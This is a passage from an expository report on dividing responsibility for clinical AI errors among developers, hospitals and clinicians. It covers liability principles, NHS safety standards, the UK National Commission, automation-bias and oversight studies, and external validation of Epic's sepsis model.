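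Under the fourth principle, the doctor is responsible for the note because she signed it. British doctors already have a professional duty to keep accurate records, and the principle gives the patient one named person to contact. But it leaves about a hundred doctors to catch 150 errors one at a time, when none of them can see the pattern or change the software.

All four principles support some check by the doctor, and the first three also require the developer to find and fix the confusion between the two numbers. The principles differ most on the hospital's duties. The hospital has heavy duties under the control principle because it sets the appointment times, few under the information principle if it never audits its notes, and none under the signature principle.

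The party that should act to prevent harm need not be the one that should pay for it. For example, it can be reasonable to expect the doctor to check the dose and still make the developer or the hospital compensate the patient if the patient is harmed.

### Who favours which principle?

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) bases duties on information and the ability to act. It is mainly for developers of general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the scribe. An organisation should take on any risk-management task for which it has enough "access to information, capability, or opportunity to develop capability" to do something constructive, or has substantially more of these than others in the supply chain. Because opportunity counts, a company that could have collected doctors' corrections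 but chose not to can't plead ignorance. But the rule can give two organisations the same task. The hospital and the scribe company could both test the software in a noisy clinic, and each could wait for the other to do it.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts who should be responsible for 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. They rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose models had a median score of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most risks. Users of AI systems scored no higher than 3, as did other people affected by AI, who mostly scored 2 or 3. When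 the experts rated vulnerability on a similar scale, both of these groups scored 4 or 5 for nearly every risk.

The rheumatologist would probably count as a user, so the panel's view is far from the signature principle. But the study provides little evidence about a clinic, because many of the risks are society-wide, such as AI-enabled weapons and the concentration of power, and no individual user can do much about those. Saeri and colleagues also defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a score of 5 doesn't show which of these an expert had in mind.

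Doctors' organisations prefer to place duties with whoever can reduce the risk. The American Medical Association published a brief in autumn 2026 that separates the duties of physicians, developers and health care organisations. Since 2019, the association's policy has been that liability should fall on those best placed to know an AI system's risks and avert the harm. Under the same policy, if an organisation's requirement to use a system prevents doctors from reducing the risk, the organisation should be liable.

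Companies that sell scribes tend to mention that clinicians sign off the notes. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, for example, an executive at Accurx, a British health-software company, says that clinicians review and sign off every note before it enters the record. The company also reviews a random sample of notes each month and uses the errors to improve the product, which is the developer's share of the work under the information principle.

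### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the danger of relying on the signature. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Public accounts nevertheless focused on the operators' mistakes.

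Tom Lawton, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues applied this idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024). A liability sink is a person who is blamed for a system's failures without having had the power to prevent them. Whether the rheumatologist is one depends on her working conditions. She knew the right dose, so she could have caught the error, unlike a nurse waiting for a sepsis alert that never comes. If the hospital gives her a minute to check each note, some blame is fair. If it adds eight patients to her clinic because the scribe saves time, it has taken away her chance to check the notes while still requiring her to sign them.

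NHS Resolution runs state-backed schemes that pay negligence claims arising from NHS care in England, and it has published guidance on how they apply to AI. The rheumatologist is therefore unlikely to pay compensation herself, but the General Medical Council could investigate her and her employer could discipline her. The NHS pays for an error in a company's software unless it can recover the money.

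Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims and complaints, wants clearer product-liability law. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer must compensate people injured by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. But it is unclear whether the Act covers software supplied on its own. (The EU's revised directive explicitly covers software, for products put on the market after 9 December 2026.) Medical Protection argues that reform would protect doctors from taking the blame for software errors and encourage developers to design safer products.

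The organisation has an obvious interest in this argument, but its point about design is sound, because only the developer can stop the software from confusing two numbers. Reform would not settle every case, though. A developer that tells doctors to check every draft could argue that buyers should expect one wrong dose in 2,000 notes, so it is not a defect.

The main objection to relieving doctors of responsibility is that they might then check less, and this has some experimental support. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from trusting the aid. Unlike students in a laboratory, doctors have other reasons to care about a patient's dose, but it would be surprising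 if accountability made no difference to them.

Too much liability can also do harm. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, warns that exaggerated fears of liability can make doctors and hospitals too cautious about adopting useful tools.

Making the developer liable doesn't require excusing the doctor, which weakens the objection. English law already allows several parties to be liable for the same injury, and the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets a court divide the cost between them. The doctor can keep a narrow duty to confirm each dose before she signs, provided the hospital gives her the time and the developer makes the doses easy to find. It would then be fair to discipline her for skipping a check she could have made, but not for the software's error rate.

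### Two safety standards for one scribe

England's NHS has a pair of safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the developer, which it calls the "manufacturer", and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys the software. NHS Digital published the 2018 editions, and NHS England later began reviewing both.

Each standard requires a plan for managing clinical risk, a hazard log, a safety case and a named Clinical Safety Officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. The developer records the hazards it can foresee in the product and gives its safety case to the hospital. The hospital then has to analyse the hazards of using that product with its own staff, settings and procedures. The EU AI Act doesn't clearly require a deployer to do this analysis. However, under both standards each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and neither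 specifies an acceptable error rate for a scribe.

Device law may not cover the scribe. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, recent guidance from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, puts scribes outside device regulation if they are intended solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes "for a clinician to review". The doctor's review is therefore part of the reason no device regulator examines such a product.

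For the wrong dose, the developer's hazard log might list a misheard number as the cause and highlighted doses as the control, with a clinician's review to catch the remaining errors. The hospital's log should start with how a crowded clinic affects that review. The hospital might guarantee time for the review, or set the scribe to leave doses blank and fill them in from the electronic prescription. The second option is better because it removes most of the hazard.

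The pair can also fail if the developer writes "clinician to review" beside every serious hazard and the hospital copies the line into its own log. Both safety cases are then complete and both officers have signed, but the only control is still the rheumatologist's review at the end of her clinic. To prevent this, the hospital's safety officer could refuse to accept any control that depends on staff until someone has timed it on a normal working day.

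### The National Commission

In September 2025 the MHRA set up the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. According to the minutes of its second meeting, members saw unclear liability as a significant obstacle to using AI in health care.

The Commission's open call for evidence received 761 responses between December 2025 and February 2026. HTN reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that current regulation was sufficient for safety and performance standards. These people and organisations chose to take part, and many had a professional or commercial interest, so the figure does not estimate what the public or NHS staff think.

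In the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026), 75% of patients and members of the public called existing liability law unfit for AI, while 62% of industry respondents thought it worked in most cases but left some uncertainty. Respondents also disagreed about who should be liable when AI contributes to harm, with some choosing the professional, others the deploying organisation and others the developer.

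An industry organisation and a health professional agreed, at least in words, that duties should follow control. The organisation wanted responsibility to depend on "who controls what", and the health professional wanted liability to align with control instead of defaulting to clinicians. This is easy to agree on in general because each party can still say the other has control. A developer can point to the doctor who signs, and the doctor can point to the developer's model. A rule based on control therefore has to name the particular things each party controls.

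MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) makes 44 recommendations, several of which concern the division of duties. The Commission wants developers, health care organisations, professionals and regulators to have distinct responsibilities within a shared system. It recommends that purchase contracts state both sides' risk controls and regulatory commitments, so that frontline staff aren't left with all the work of keeping a product safe after launch. It also wants the health departments to produce a readiness toolkit to help organisations assess whether they have the controls and governance to use a product safely.

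The Commission also proposes staged authorisation. A promising device could go first to organisations that have shown they are ready for AI, which would use it with extra controls and collect evidence towards full authorisation. This gives the early duties to the organisations most capable of carrying them out. But evidence from a well-staffed teaching hospital may not predict how the device will perform in a small one, so the later stages should include some ordinary hospitals.

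Medical Protection welcomed the Commission's warning that clinicians could become a liability sink, and its view that professionals should not answer for risks they can't realistically manage. But it was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendation on product-liability law. The criticism is fair, because the Commission asked the health department to bring organisations together so that patients have access to redress, but left open who would compensate the rheumatologist's patient. A contract between the hospital and the developer can settle that, but only if the hospital is able to negotiate.

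HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, says in *Our response to the National Commission recommendations on safe adoption of AI* that managing the safety of AI isn't the job of any one organisation. But each part of the task still needs a single owner, as with the joint responsibility that NIST recommends.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). But Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the government has committed only to "exploring" staged authorisation, and will publish a plan with timelines and responsibilities for all the recommendations by spring 2027. In 2027 the MHRA will also consult on which AI products count as medical devices, which could change the regulatory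 status of scribes. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the agency is now recruiting developers for the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which it will test ways to monitor AI devices after deployment.

### What can a purchase contract fix?

A hospital can write both sides' risk controls into a contract without waiting for the government's plan. For the hypothetical scribe, the main terms might look like this.

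| Who | Risk control | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Highlights every dose in the draft and links it to the recording. | The hospital may withhold payment until the feature works. |
| Developer | Reports the rate of wrong doses across all customers every three months. The rate must not exceed 1 note in 2,000. | The hospital may leave without penalty. |
| Developer | Warns every customer within one working day of finding a dangerous pattern of errors. | The developer pays for any harm that a prompt warning would have prevented. |
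| Hospital | Allows doctors at least one minute to check each note. | The hospital stops using the scribe in that clinic. |
| Hospital | Compares 200 notes a month with the recordings and sends any errors to the developer. | The developer may suspend the service until the checks resume. |

The doctor isn't a party to the contract, so her duty to confirm the doses has to come from her employer's procedures and her profession's rules.

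The Stanford law professor Michelle Mello thinks American hospitals can get terms like these. She told Stanford HAI that many companies want to sell, often in exchange for patient data, which puts hospitals "in a great position to bargain". She recommends that hospitals negotiate over disclaimers and use the licensing contract to make developers carry a fair share of the liability. But the data that hospitals would trade belongs partly to their patients. In the Commission's call for evidence, 82% of patients and members of the public said current regulation of data governance and privacy was insufficient.

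A GP practice with five doctors is in a much weaker position. It will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms, which may require it to reimburse the developer for claims. Under English law, a business can't use a contract to exclude its liability for negligently injuring someone. But in *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire) Ltd* (1987), the Court of Appeal upheld a term that passed the cost of one business's negligence to another, because the victim's family still received compensation. The practice could therefore have to pay for a misheard dose that it could not have prevented.

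A small buyer also can't easily check whether the developer is keeping its promises. To be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than 1 in 2,000, someone has to check about 6,000 notes without finding a wrong dose, since (1 − 1/2,000)^6,000 is about 0.05. At ten minutes a note, that takes 1,000 hours. If the error rate is 1 in 2,000 and the practice checks 50 notes a month, it has only about a one in four chance of finding a wrong dose in a year. The small audit is still worth doing, because it would almost certainly find one if the error rate were ten times as high.

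If 50 practices shared the work, each would have to check only 120 notes, which takes 20 hours. They could also negotiate together, or the NHS could agree one set of terms for all of them, with the error rates published for every practice to read. This would help small buyers more than advising each of them to write a better contract.

Some problems would remain even with good terms. The company that makes the language model inside the scribe usually isn't a party to the contract, so the practice can't demand anything from it directly. A promise to pay for harm is worth little if a start-up has neither money nor insurance, so the terms should require proof of insurance. And the rheumatologist may still miss a wrong digit at the end of a long clinic, even if the contract guarantees her a minute for each note.

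## Can frontline users do what oversight requirements ask of them?

An oversight requirement makes a person responsible for catching a system's mistakes. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to override it. The rheumatologist in the invented hospital has this job when she signs the scribe's notes, and the night nurse has it when she responds to a sepsis alert. Either of them can prevent harm only if she notices that the output is wrong, knows the right answer, has time to check, and is allowed to overrule the system. Most of the research is about noticing errors, and most of it tests doctors on written cases.

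### Do users notice errors?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues studied the effect of faulty advice in a randomised study of 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. They read cases of acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Advice from an ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points. Advice from a deliberately biased model, which for instance diagnosed pneumonia too readily in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points.

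About half of the participants also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, information that should have helped expose the bias. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. This was 2.3 points less than the fall among participants who didn't see the explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval includes a benefit of up to 7 points, so such explanations may help a little, but a hospital couldn't rely on them as its main safeguard.

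Language models produce fluent explanations, which could make their errors harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

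The score covers all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the doctors given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on the other three. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. But the trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from doctors not receiving helpful advice rather than from abandoning correct diagnoses.

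In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied errors that an AI system called CORA made itself, rather than planted errors. They gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

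Most of the harmful changes happened when the sources looked convincing. When physicians were initially right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the questions with plausible sources may have been harder. Even so, it would be unwise to rely on citation checks alone for oversight.

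Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses review 10 past intensive-care cases and rate how worried they were about each patient (*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, AI Frontiers, 2025). When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. A fall of more than 100% means that they worried more about non-emergency patients than about emergency patients.

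In the study described in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants could see patients' vital signs and laboratory results the whole time, but highlighting the relevant data made little difference once they had seen the AI's prediction. Most participants were undergraduates. Experienced nurses might do better, but the study included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to show whether they do.

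All of these experiments probably contained far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. In the Pakistani trial, half the recommendations in one group were wrong, whereas the invented scribe gets a dose wrong in one note in 2,000. People are more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for a tool among other objects. They missed it 7% of the time when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Doctors may take more care with real patients, but as models improve, their remaining errors may become harder to catch because they are rarer.

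### Do users know better than the system?

The rheumatologist knows the right dose because she said it aloud, but a nurse who doubts a sepsis alert or a radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of an image has to rely on their own skill.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists. It fell less among the most experienced, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

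Less experienced staff also have the most to gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but didn't help specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of that gain. A hospital will therefore be tempted to give AI to the people least able to correct it, such as junior doctors working alone at night.

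Experts may also lose skill if they lean on AI. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks possible growths in the bowel. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648.

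Critics have objected to the before-and-after design. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried in the second. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for. Three months is a short time for 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software's prompt. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then measure how well they all perform without it. The study gives hospitals a good reason to measure unaided performance, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the decline.

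The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which had 1,692 respondents, shows that doctors are aware of the risk of skill loss, but its two best-known figures are easy to misread. The 81% counted as aware of or using AI in their practice includes 72% who use at least one tool and 9% who aren't sure which tools their practice offers. The 88% who are concerned about skill loss include people who are only mildly concerned. While 28% were somewhat or very concerned about their own skills, 70% were about those of medical students and residents. These are opinions and can't show that anyone's skills have declined. But the worry about trainees is reasonable, because someone who has always worked with AI may never learn to manage without it.

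### Do staff have time to check?

In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Karen Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 software alerts that warned doctors about possible prescribing errors. Doctors overrode 52.6% of them, and the researchers judged only 53% of a sample of those overrides to be appropriate. These alerts mostly followed fixed rules and predate today's AI, but they show why an override rate is hard to interpret on its own. Staff may override many alerts because the alerts are poor or because they have stopped reading them, and a system with few overrides may be accurate or may have users who approve everything.

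The number of alerts affects how people respond to them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Jessica Ancker and colleagues, 2017) followed 112 primary-care clinicians and found that their likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. The invented hospital's limit of 180 sepsis alerts a month therefore protects nursing hours and also makes nurses more likely to act on the alerts they get.

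Written drafts create a different kind of work, because staff have to review and correct them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 health professionals in New York City whose software drafted replies to patients' messages. They used 19.4% of the drafts. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to review. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary-care doctors at a large rural health system. It warns that correcting a bad draft can use up the time the draft was supposed to save.

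Social workers in Britain face the same problem with transcription tools. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, interviewed 39 of them in 17 councils. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that many said the tools saved time, but that their views differed widely on how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for oversight. Evaluations of the tools concentrated on efficiency. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, published by the professional body BASW, quotes the institute's warning that frontline staff have to "navigate these challenges on their own". Interviews can't show how many errors reach people's care records. But if a council counts the time a tool saves and ignores the time staff spend checking its output, social workers who skip the check will look the most productive.

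In the hypothetical scribe contract, the hospital promises one minute per note, which comes to 5,000 hours a year. It has to subtract those hours from the time it expects the scribe to save.

### May staff overrule the system?

In *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (2023), the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Lisa Bannon described how a sepsis alert flagged a leukaemia patient in the care of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California. Beebe was sure that his cancer, not sepsis, had triggered the alert. Hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis procedure unless a doctor agreed to override it, and she believed she would be disciplined if she turned out to be wrong, so she took the blood sample.

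Bannon also reported a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were against a patient's interests. Of these, 17% said they could override it, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% couldn't override it at all. The union campaigns on this issue and the respondents may not be typical, so the percentages are rough. But a nurse in Beebe's position may notice an error, know the right response and have plenty of time, and still be unable to override the algorithm.

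There are also reasons to limit overrides, since nurses sometimes dismiss correct alerts and a blood test does little harm compared with untreated sepsis. A sensible rule would let a nurse call for help whenever she is worried, whatever the alert shows. It would also let her decline a test after recording her reason, and a doctor would review the decision soon afterwards.

Few researchers have studied how nurses oversee AI on real wards. One exception, *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use* (Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues, 2026), reports an audit of 87 nurses at a 1,050-bed Romanian hospital who used software that warns when patients are getting worse. Hospital procedure required the nurses to record that they had verified each output, and to report any that was implausible or conflicted with other findings. The audit covered ten interactions per nurse, and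 44 nurses (50.6%) met all five of its criteria every time. Of the 61 nurses who had at least one output they should have reported, 38 reported every one.

The audit measured documentation, so a nurse could record a check she never made, or catch every error and still fail for leaving out the software's version number. Nurses with training in AI governance did better than those without it (70.3% against 36.0%), but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers weighted the groups to make them more alike.

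### When do people and AI do better together?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to do better where people alone outperformed the AI, probably because they could tell when to ignore it. Where the AI alone was better, adding a person tended to lower performance.

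Pathologists did better with AI assistance in a 2018 study by David Steiner and colleagues, most of them at Google, *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes for Metastatic Breast Cancer*. Six pathologists examined 70 slides with and without software that outlined suspicious areas. They were more accurate with the software than either they or the software were alone. They found 91% of very small tumours with it and 83% without it, and took about one minute on each of those slides instead of two. The study was small, and the software's developer ran it. The pathologists could check each suggestion immediately by examining the tissue, whereas a risk score for sepsis gives a nurse nothing comparable to examine. The highlighted doses in the scribe's drafts would work in a similar way to the outlined areas, because the doctor can check them by playing back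 the recording.

The order in which the clinician and the AI give their opinions also matters. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American clinicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they gave their opinion before seeing the AI's, and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone scored slightly higher than either group that used it, though the difference could be due to chance.

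Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people, including physicians, defer more to AI when they see its recommendation first. This is compatible with Everett and colleagues' result because deferring helped in their trial, where the AI was usually right and contained no planted errors. Clinicians whose job is to catch errors should write down their own view first, but the AI shouldn't see it before giving its own. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

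Software can also direct users' attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score and colour came from the average rating of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both the benchmark accuracy and the ratings, the trial can't show which one helped. If all the models share a mistake, a green light could make a doctor more confident in a wrong answer.

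### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He found that the evidence gives little reason to think people can do what the policies ask. He argued that the policies can also make matters worse by legitimising flawed or controversial systems, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The official's presence makes the system look safer than it is, and the agency can avoid asking whether it should use the system at all.

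Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision in question and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject that justification.

Defenders of oversight reply that it can work if someone designs it properly and measures the results. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Morey, Rayo and Woods want organisations to test people and AI together before deployment, on cases where the AI does well, struggles or fails, and to report the results for each type of case separately because an average can hide a rare disaster. Some evidence also suggests that doctors catch errors. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study kept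 their correct answer when CORA gave a wrong one in 31 of 48 cases (about 65%).

This reply accepts much of Green's case, since he also wants evidence before deployment. A check that catches 65% of errors is useful if the hospital expects it to catch only that many and adds other controls, but it is dangerous if the safety case assumes it catches them all. Green's other point holds even if oversight works well. A social worker could catch every error in software that ranks people for home care, and the council might still have no good reason to ration care that way.

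### What should an oversight requirement specify?

Proposals for AI in nursing often recommend measuring whether staff carried out a check. *NAIL-G*, a proposed framework, suggests tracking the percentage of AI recommendations that staff independently verify and document. This percentage is easy to collect, but a ward could reach 100% and still miss every error. A better measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that staff correct before they can cause harm. Measuring this requires knowing which outputs are wrong, and the simplest way to know is to insert some wrong outputs deliberately.

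Airport security services already do this. Their software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, records whether the screener spots them, and then reveals that they were fake. The invented hospital, where about a hundred doctors use the scribe, could write a similar requirement:

> Before signing a note, the doctor confirms every dose against her memory or the recording. Clinic schedules include one minute per patient for this. She may correct or discard any draft, or stop using the scribe, without asking permission. Each month, the Clinical Safety Officer plants one wrong dose in a draft for each doctor. Over three months, doctors must catch at least 240 of the 300 planted errors. If they catch fewer, the scribe leaves all doses blank from the next working day until doctors have passed a new test on practice notes.

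As with the sepsis alert, the lower end of the 95% interval for 240 out of 300 is about 75%, though the real uncertainty is a little greater because each doctor contributes three results. The scribe produces about 150 wrong doses a year. About 30 will get into patients' records if doctors catch 80% of them, and about 90 if they catch 40%. The hospital can replace "clinician to review" in its safety case with the measured figure.

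The software must restore the correct dose as soon as the doctor signs, before the note goes anywhere, and the hospital has to test that step first. The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as 50 for 15, since absurd doses would inflate the catch rate. Doctors should know about the tests, and managers should use the results to fix clinics and software, not to discipline people. With planted errors, each doctor would see about 13 wrong doses a year instead of one or two. This may keep her more alert, so the measured catch rate holds only while the tests continue.

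A hospital can test whether a sepsis alert makes nurses less careful by replaying old records on a training screen, including those of patients the alert missed. It can't run this test on real patients who may have sepsis, because that would mean deliberately giving nurses false reassurance. Some nurses would see each record with the alert's output and others would see it without. If the nurses who see the output recognise fewer of the missed patients, the alert is making them less careful, and the hospital's estimate of three to ten late treatments a month is too low.

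## Do organisations carry out the checks that frameworks ask for?

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI report having tested at least some of it on their own patients. Fewer than half report both checking most of their models for accuracy and bias and monitoring them after launch. Outsiders know little about how good those checks are. A check can fail because nobody does it, because it uses the wrong population, or because the result changes nothing, and all three have happened with the best-known sepsis alert in the United States.

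### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from tests at three sites. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a condition than to one without it. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing.

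In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Its AUROC was only 0.63. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis and missed the other 1,700 or so, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. With the same sensitivity, the invented hospital's alert would catch 16 or 17 of its 50 monthly cases instead of 40. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, because it flagged only 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of the total, whom they had not already treated promptly.

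Part of the gap came from how Epic had built and tested the model. The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. Epic had also tested the model against non-clinical records of who had sepsis rather than clinical criteria.

In November 2022 Epic released a second version. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as trained locally and based on a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, who had led the Michigan study, then led a larger study of the new version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It covered 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four American health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version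 on the same patients. When the researchers set each threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, roughly twice the old version's share.

The 60% figure excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there. Some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that doctors didn't need an alert, but a hospital with a slow laboratory should expect the model to catch less than 60% of cases. The study also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

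The new version is clearly better, but many hospitals hadn't switched to it. Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Some Epic models perform about as well in outside tests as the company reports, while others do worse. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled outside tests of several of them. A score that predicts when patients will deteriorate had an AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as Epic's figure of 0.80, but one that identifies patients near the end of life had an AUROC of 0.76, well below Epic's 0.89. A hospital cannot tell which of Epic's figures to trust until somebody tests the models.

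### How many hospitals test their models?

In January 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues published 2023 survey results in *Health Affairs*. Healthcare Dive reported that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

The most recent federal figures come from Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested at least one model for accuracy, 74% had tested for bias, and 79% had monitored or evaluated a model after launch. Fewer had done this for most or all of their models, as the table shows. (Nong's figures are very close to the 2023 results on this stricter measure, so they probably leave out hospitals that tested only a few.)

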